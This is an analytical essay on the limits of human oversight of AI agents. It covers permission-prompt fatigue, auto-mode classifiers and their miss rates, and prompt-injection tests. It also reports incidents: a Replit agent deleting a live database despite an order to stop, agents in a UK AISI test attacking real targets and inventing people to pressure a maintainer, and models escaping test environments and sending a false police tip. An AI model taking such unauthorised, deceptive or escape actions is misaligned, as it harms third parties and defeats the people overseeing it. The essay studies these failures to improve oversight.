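The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge than a line of code. But a user can reject a plan because of taste or a change of mind, so the 39% isn't a detection rate either.

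The approval rates also exclude actions that ran without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic also studied how people change as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI research, new users let Claude approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

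Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but people who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that some of the shift may come from users changing a default they never liked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

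Interrupting an agent works only if somebody is watching it. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch in full. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic measured the detection rate directly with a seeded error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

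Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with review fatigue. The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed too, though testers missed far more than people did in Wolfe's experiments with rare targets.

The result may understate how often real users catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure, because it was about to make an automatic alternative the default. However, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. Even if real users caught four times as many of the planted commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

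Anthropic ran the same commands past its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The two sets of results show what a person might add to the automatic check:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, so asking this kind of user to approve whatever it allows would achieve very little.

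### Taking the person out

Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a live database. Most of the reforms in the earlier cases added a person or gave an existing one more to do, but Anthropic built *auto mode*, in which a classifier rather than a person decides whether an action may go ahead. In August 2026 it made this the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

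The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks any doubtful action that is not on a list of safe ones, and a slower stage then reconsiders what the filter blocked. In an early test on 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, the filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together stopped 0.4%. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. The classifier is therefore a more independent check than a person who has just read the agent's confident account of its actions.

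The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The sample is also slightly biased against people, or perhaps against the classifier, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that a person or system flagged later, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

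In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A careful user would know this at once, and Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the 13.6%, since an engineer who reviews one important change a day has a much easier job than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. However, the experiment did not test such engineers.

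The data from ordinary use are less convincing than the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If, for example, the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of sessions compared with 0.063% in manual mode.

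OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second agent gives the approval. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack both companies' agents with instructions hidden in material they would read. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19% of the time with no reviewer and 6% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded with no check, so this result provides almost no evidence about how well auto mode stops attacks.

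### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. He eventually recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced several changes. Replit would automatically separate the database an agent works on during development from the one customers use, make it easier to restore a project from a backup, and add a mode in which users could discuss a plan without the agent changing any code.

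The separation is the strongest of these measures, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever mistake it makes. Backups make a deletion less harmful. The planning mode gives users a better way to check what the agent plans to do, but they have to choose to use it. Lemkin's instruction to stop was also a kind of human control, and it failed because nothing enforced it.

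In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages in its online shop, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code responsible. It had blamed a December 2025 outage in its cloud business on an engineer's overly broad access rights rather than on the AI tool the engineer was using, and had then required a second person to review access to live systems.

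If Amazon is right about the causes, a sign-off that covers only AI-assisted changes would have missed most of the shop's outages. Narrower access rights would address the December outage more directly than a second reviewer, who might well approve the same overly broad access.

Senior approval may still help, since advanced programmers did much better than beginners in *Looks Fine to Me*. But AI tools also let junior engineers produce more code, and a senior engineer who has to approve all of it will have less time for each change. Amazon could test the rule by comparing outages per thousand changes before and after it, using changes that did not need the approval as a comparison group. A fall in the number of outages alone could be regression to the mean.

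### The maintainer who refused

The best example of a successful human check in this period comes from outside the AI companies, in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It had given them real internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to see what the models could do.

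UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment.

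UK AISI has found no real-world harm and gives human review much of the credit. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer had several advantages over a user who clicks through permission prompts. The proposal came from a stranger, so the maintainer had no record of good work to trust. The maintainer could read the code itself and take as long as necessary. The project stayed as it was unless the maintainer accepted the change, so doing nothing was safe. People performed best under similar conditions in earlier experiments, which is a good argument for keeping human review where outside code enters a project.

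But one refusal can't establish a detection rate, and other maintainers may be more tired or more trusting. AI agents also make it easy to send plausible proposals to thousands of projects. If that happens, the maintainers' work would become more like the testers'.

AISI's own staff did less well as a checkpoint. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July 2026, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved. Citigroup made a similar mistake with its loosened price threshold.

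AISI is adding finer controls on what agents can reach over the internet, and staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and extra checks that a task is solvable in the intended way. In some of the runs, a faulty prompt had made going beyond the task appear necessary for success, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

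### What the AI companies changed

The AISI incident was one of several that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No team of people could have approved so many agents' actions one by one.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly and left the internet connection open.

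Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests while it added more layers. Its own tests now run with a classifier that detects escape attempts. The classifier blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, the same order as in a stock exchange's trading halt.

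Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules. By default, they should run evaluations without internet access, and they should check before each one that it is off. Their instructions should tell the model what it may not do, rather than only claim that something is impossible. In the July incidents, Claude had read that it had no internet access, which may have made it doubt that the systems it reached were real.

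People kept a larger role in checking Anthropic's *training environments*, the practice tasks on which a model learns. Faulty environments can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious ones, and a person decides what to do with them. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss, and it has kept some high-risk environments out of use until someone reviews them by hand. The second measure is safer if reviewers fall behind, because unreviewed environments stay out of use.

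In another reform that October, Anthropic responded to unintended actions by its models by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In July an agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

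The false tip came before the August reforms, so it isn't evidence against them, but it does show how slow a human review of past records can be. Cutting off web access is a hard limit that should prevent this kind of failure in evaluations, though it also makes them less realistic. It doesn't prevent failures by the agents that Anthropic's staff use in their daily work, which account for some of the cases.

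OpenAI's reported measures after the break-in are harder to classify. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing models first to selected partners, slowing some releases and pausing some training. These measures limit who is exposed to a model and give staff time to find problems, but they don't have a person review an agent's actions before they take effect or technically limit what an agent can do inside a test. Whether OpenAI's tests are now safer depends mostly on how it has changed the test environments and the monitoring.

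Sorted by what actually stops the agent, the main reforms look like this:

| Organisation | Reform | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate live and development databases | Technical limit |
| Replit | Planning mode | The user |
| Amazon | Senior approval of AI-assisted code | A second engineer |
| Anthropic | Auto mode | Classifier, with a person as fallback |
| Anthropic | Blocking of escape attempts in tests | Classifier, which then alerts a person |
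| Anthropic | No live web access in internal evaluations | Technical limit |
| AISI | Finer network controls | Technical limit |
| AISI | Monitoring during each run | Software that can block, or staff it alerts |

Apart from Amazon, these organisations have mostly moved people from approving actions to setting limits and responding to alarms. That fits the evidence from the permission prompts. As a result, much now depends on how well the classifiers work and whether someone keeps the limits up to date.

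### What it would take to judge these reforms

Most of the reforms are only a few months old, so it is too early to say whether they have prevented anything. The more common a failure was, the sooner it will be possible to tell. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. If that rate had not changed, the chance of 13 runs in a row without such actions would be just under 5%. AISI could therefore get a first answer within days by repeating the test with its new controls, ideally against a simulated internet.

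In practice it would need more than 13 runs, because the 21% is uncertain and the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Improvement would be much harder to show for the three incidents that Anthropic found in 141,006 runs. By the rule of three, it would take about 141,000 further runs without an incident to reject the idea that nothing had improved. An AI company can manage that many runs, but the comparison is fair only if the company searches the new records as thoroughly as the old ones.

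A more awkward problem is that the models keep changing. By the time a company has collected enough runs, it will often be testing a new model, which may be better behaved or better at getting around its restrictions. Comparing this year's incidents with last year's would then confuse the effect of the reform with that of the new model. Companies can avoid this by testing the old and new safeguards on the same model and tasks.

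Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a similar test on auto mode. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed, then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary use, but the improvement on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic had not merely fixed the examples it was given.

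The equivalent test for human sign-offs like Amazon's would be to plant errors in the changes senior engineers review and count how many they catch, both on days with few changes and on days with many. Companies would also need to publish how many actions their agents take and agree on what counts as an incident.

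## Rules that answer AI failures with human oversight

Replit, Amazon and the AI companies added most of their controls after something had gone wrong. This is *reactive oversight*, in which an organisation or a government waits for incidents and then adds controls. Laws can work this way too, by requiring companies to report incidents and correct the causes. The European Union's AI Act does this, but also requires human oversight of some systems before anything has gone wrong.

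### Is it reasonable to wait for failures?

The best argument for waiting until a system fails is that real failures reveal what forecasts miss. Boeing tested how pilots responded to MCAS without simulating the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, and the Lion Air crash exposed the omission. Waiting also directs money toward preventing a repeat of harms that have occurred. Designers can imagine thousands of ways an AI system might fail, but they can't afford to guard against all of them.

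Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, discusses a formula that American courts use to decide whether someone was careless. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a check costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $10 million. It is worth having if the loss has more than a 2% chance of happening each year. Before any incident, reasonable people might put that chance anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, so the formula settles nothing. Htin wants companies to report major failures, and even near misses, to a central database. This would improve estimates of P, and a company could no longer call a risk unforeseeable if it had already appeared there many times.

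Reactive oversight works badly for rare catastrophes. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening for ten years, and a purely reactive regulator would do nothing about it in that time. Smaller incidents can warn of a catastrophe, but only if they have the same cause and somebody reports them. For example, the Lion Air crew that landed safely after such an incident left the most useful information out of its report.

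A new human check also tends to address only the kind of failure that prompted it. After its mistake in 2018, Citigroup required a senior trader to approve orders without a price limit, but this did not stop a later order that was thousands of times too large.

Attention to safety also fades. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found that drug companies focused more on safety after a serious error, but later shifted back to other goals, such as innovation, and forgot some of what they had learned. Drug companies differ from AI companies in many ways, but Citigroup's loosened price threshold, which nobody reviewed for two years, fits this pattern. A reform may therefore look best in its first year, while people still remember why it was introduced.

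### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The AI Act's human oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in certain products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and asylum decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

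The rules would directly cover few of the systems in the earlier sections, with medical AI the main exception. The Act excludes military systems, and aircraft and cars mostly have their own safety laws. Much of the high-risk classification depends on what a system is for, so a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

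- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and Skitka's experiment showed that awareness is a weak remedy.

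The Act also gives the duty concerning automation bias to the provider, which builds the system, although the deployer, which uses it, controls how many cases each reviewer gets and how tired they are. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with the provider's duty and require deployers to address the causes of automation bias that they control.

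An extra rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as picking faces out of a crowd with a camera, bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is one of the few laws to require something close to an independent check. But EU or national lawmakers can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and in these areas a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

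The rule addresses a real need. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. A second officer with the same trust in the system would not help much.

### When the rules start to apply

The rules for high-risk AI systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

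One reason was that technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The delay matters because Article 14 gives little detail on how to oversee a system well. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would give companies clearer guidance.

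The Omnibus also clarified that if a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff, too. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

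*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread violations and certain other serious incidents. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

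Sources disagree about when this duty begins. The same site gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The amended *Article 113* postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those apply, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on, so the central bank's dates are probably right in practice.

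Article 55 separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. This duty has applied since August 2025.

### Human review under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

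Laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions give companies a reason to add a person who does very little. Green found that 20 of 41 laws and policies on government algorithms restrict solely automated decisions, and argues that, at least by the letter of such laws, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction.

Regulators and courts have tried to close this loophole. Britain's data protection authority says that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The score therefore falls under Article 22 even if the lender's employee makes the final decision.

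The EDPS suggests that organisations should treat a system as if it ran autonomously when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool. The presumption is sensible, although frequent agreement could also mean that the tool was usually right.

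It is difficult to prove that a particular reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one wrong decision is rarely enough, and that people may not agree on the right answer to questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the reviewers' training and check timestamps for signs of inattention. A record of two-second approvals would be good evidence that a reviewer was approving decisions without checking them, but a low number of overrides would not. A regulator that treated few overrides as good evidence would encourage reviewers to overturn correct decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about this kind of overcorrection.

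### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, the AI models that take the most computing power to train. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

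SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also includes cases where a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the agent incidents of 2026 injured nobody and took place during tests, so the law may not have required reports on them. Oversight added in response to failures can prevent worse ones only if people learn from near misses like these.

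Neither state law requires a person to approve what a model does. They require information about failures and leave the remedy to the company.

### Which laws require proof that oversight works?

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can effectively oversee | No detection rate, although oversight must be effective |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers with training and authority | No test of how many errors they catch |
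| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement or, in some cases, review on request | Guidance requires real influence on the decision, but not accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Incident reports, investigation and corrective action | A record of failures, but no test of the correction |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Incident reports | A record of failures |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that human oversight works, because it uses the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier think providers will be tempted to comply with a notice about automation bias, which they argue would make the requirement meaningless. Courts could adopt their stricter reading, but the text does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. Neither does the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at least requires realistic testing.

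### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green has two objections to these policies. First, people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They often follow wrong recommendations and override right ones, so letting them override an algorithm does not by itself improve decisions. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. American courts have reasoned this way about criminal sentencing, allowing imperfect risk scores because judges keep their discretion.

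The first objection is a little too strong. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and YouTube made far more wrongful removals when it cut human review. But the second objection applies even if people sometimes succeed, as long as agencies assume without checking that they will.

Green would replace this assumption with a two-stage process. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green would not allow an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with human oversight.

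This would require the government to test whether a reviewer helps before adding one, instead of finding out years later, as it usually does. Testing would take time and money, and a small town may have too few cases for a good trial. While the agency gathers evidence, it keeps making decisions the old way, which may be worse. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so the agency should compare the new process with its current one rather than with perfection. The board that gives public approval could also become a rubber stamp, so if it approves every justification, it needs the same scrutiny as a clerk who approves every decision.

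### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Elish, who researches the social effects of AI, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the company and its technology by absorbing the blame.

Htin applies the idea to a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver meant to supervise it was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

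The driver was plainly careless, but people supervising a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had chosen to depend on someone supervising one for hours. Punishing the driver gives the next driver a reason to be careful, but does much less to make the company redesign the job.

Reviewers in offices can face a similar problem. Htin describes social workers who face blame for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm and a child then dies, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The safest choice for the worker's career may differ from the best decision for the family. The EDPS also warns that operators may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right.

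Removing the human would not solve this, because then perhaps nobody would answer for the harm. Htin would make developers liable unless they can show that they followed a recognised safety standard, and deployers liable if they gave a person an impossible job. This matches blame more closely to control. But a company can also follow a standard just on paper, so the proposal would work only as well as the standard.

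### Review as a right to be heard

Some defenders of human review think it can be worthwhile even if it corrects few errors. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to listen, explain the decision and have the power to change it. Reuben Binns, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that justice in an individual case requires human judgement, because general rules can't anticipate everything that matters about a person. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm.

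Dignity is a good argument for giving people an appeal, but a poor one for having a clerk click to approve each decision. A clerk who spends ten seconds approving an algorithm's decision does not hear the affected person's side or give reasons, and that person may never learn that the clerk exists. If the purpose is dignity, lawmakers should ask whether people can find the appeal, get an explanation and reach someone who can reverse the decision.

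Elish's work also suggests that a reviewer is usefully accountable only with the time and authority to decide differently. A reviewer who lacks either gives the organisation someone to blame but cannot answer for the decision.

Green's objections are harder to answer. Appeals place the burden on people who have already been harmed, and many don't know how to appeal or can't wait for a decision. Appeals also fix only one case at a time. In 2020 Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Hundreds of thousands of individual appeals would have been a bad way to correct one faulty method, which the government abandoned after protests.

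The right to be heard therefore justifies keeping appeals even when they rarely change the outcome, but it does not justify using a system that makes too many errors. An agency should not be able to cite its appeals process as evidence that the system is accurate.

### What better rules could require

Laws could require seeded error tests, in which companies plant errors among the outputs that reviewers check, at least for systems that can do serious harm. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a detection rate to within ten percentage points. To keep planted errors to one in 100, a company would need to hide them among about 10,000 outputs. Checking those at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, but reviewers would be doing most of that work anyway. Most of the extra work would be making realistic errors and keeping them from causing harm. Anthropic's test of permission prompts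 shows how much such tests can reveal. There is less evidence that testing alone makes reviewers better.

Caps on workload would address fatigue more directly. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which supports a cap, although no one compared testers assigned to shorter and longer sessions. Under a cap, checking every output can require a large staff. If a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all requires about 42 people working eight hours without a break. Ten reviewers could check only 2,400.

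The rule must therefore also specify what happens to the outputs that nobody reviews. If they go ahead, the company is checking only a sample. If they wait, the delay may be harmful, but it gives the company a reason to hire more reviewers or reduce errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that AI agents can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene, so a cap may in practice require companies to use fewer agents or more automatic limits. Companies also have to make sure that reviewers do the work themselves. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, mentions that several contractors OpenAI hired to grade its models' answers reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

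The evidence for giving approvers independent information is good but uneven. Such information helped Citigroup's trader, and the Patriot crews lacked it. Htin suggests that judges should record their reasoning before they see a risk score and reconcile the two if they differ. In the heart-sound trial, however, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's output did no better when the AI malfunctioned. A second data source or a third reader for disagreements would probably help more than changing the order in which approvers see information, but would cost more. Either makes sense for a few serious decisions a day, but not for every email an agent drafts.

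Hard limits are the best option for irreversible actions when someone can define the dangerous ones in advance. Examples are Citigroup's new basket limit and Replit's separation of databases. Such limits are often cheap to build. Their main drawback is that they also block good actions, such as urgent prescriptions. A rule should therefore require regular review of the limit and a quick way to request an exception from someone other than the person it stopped. Hard limits help much less with errors that look like ordinary work, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

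An expiry date would make an organisation justify keeping a new check after, say, two years. Without one, checks tend to accumulate, because removing a safeguard is embarrassing if something then goes wrong. There is little direct evidence for expiry dates. The experience of the children's intensive care unit that dropped most of its double checks suggests that some checks may be unnecessary. But a safeguard against a rare disaster will usually have caught nothing in its first two years. The expiry date should therefore trigger a test with planted errors, and the check should lapse only if it fails the test or a better control replaces it. The test would also remind people of the problem at about the time when organisations begin to forget it.

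Outsiders could see whether a failure came back if companies published their incidents by type, the amount of use and the date of each reform. Most companies already record some of this, so collecting it should cost less than hiring reviewers, but they fear that publishing it would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The companies that look hardest for failures will also seem the most dangerous, as Tesla's crash reports illustrate. From 2027 California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives, without identifying companies. That protects companies that report honestly, but outsiders won't be able to match an incident to a reform. Researchers could do so if regulators gave them confidential access to the full records.

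Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used the surgical checklist, but not whether it helped. Under a similar rule, AI companies could report that a person had approved nearly all of their agents' actions without showing whether the approvals helped. A requirement to publish the number of failures, along with how much people used the system, would be harder to meet just by having someone approve each action.
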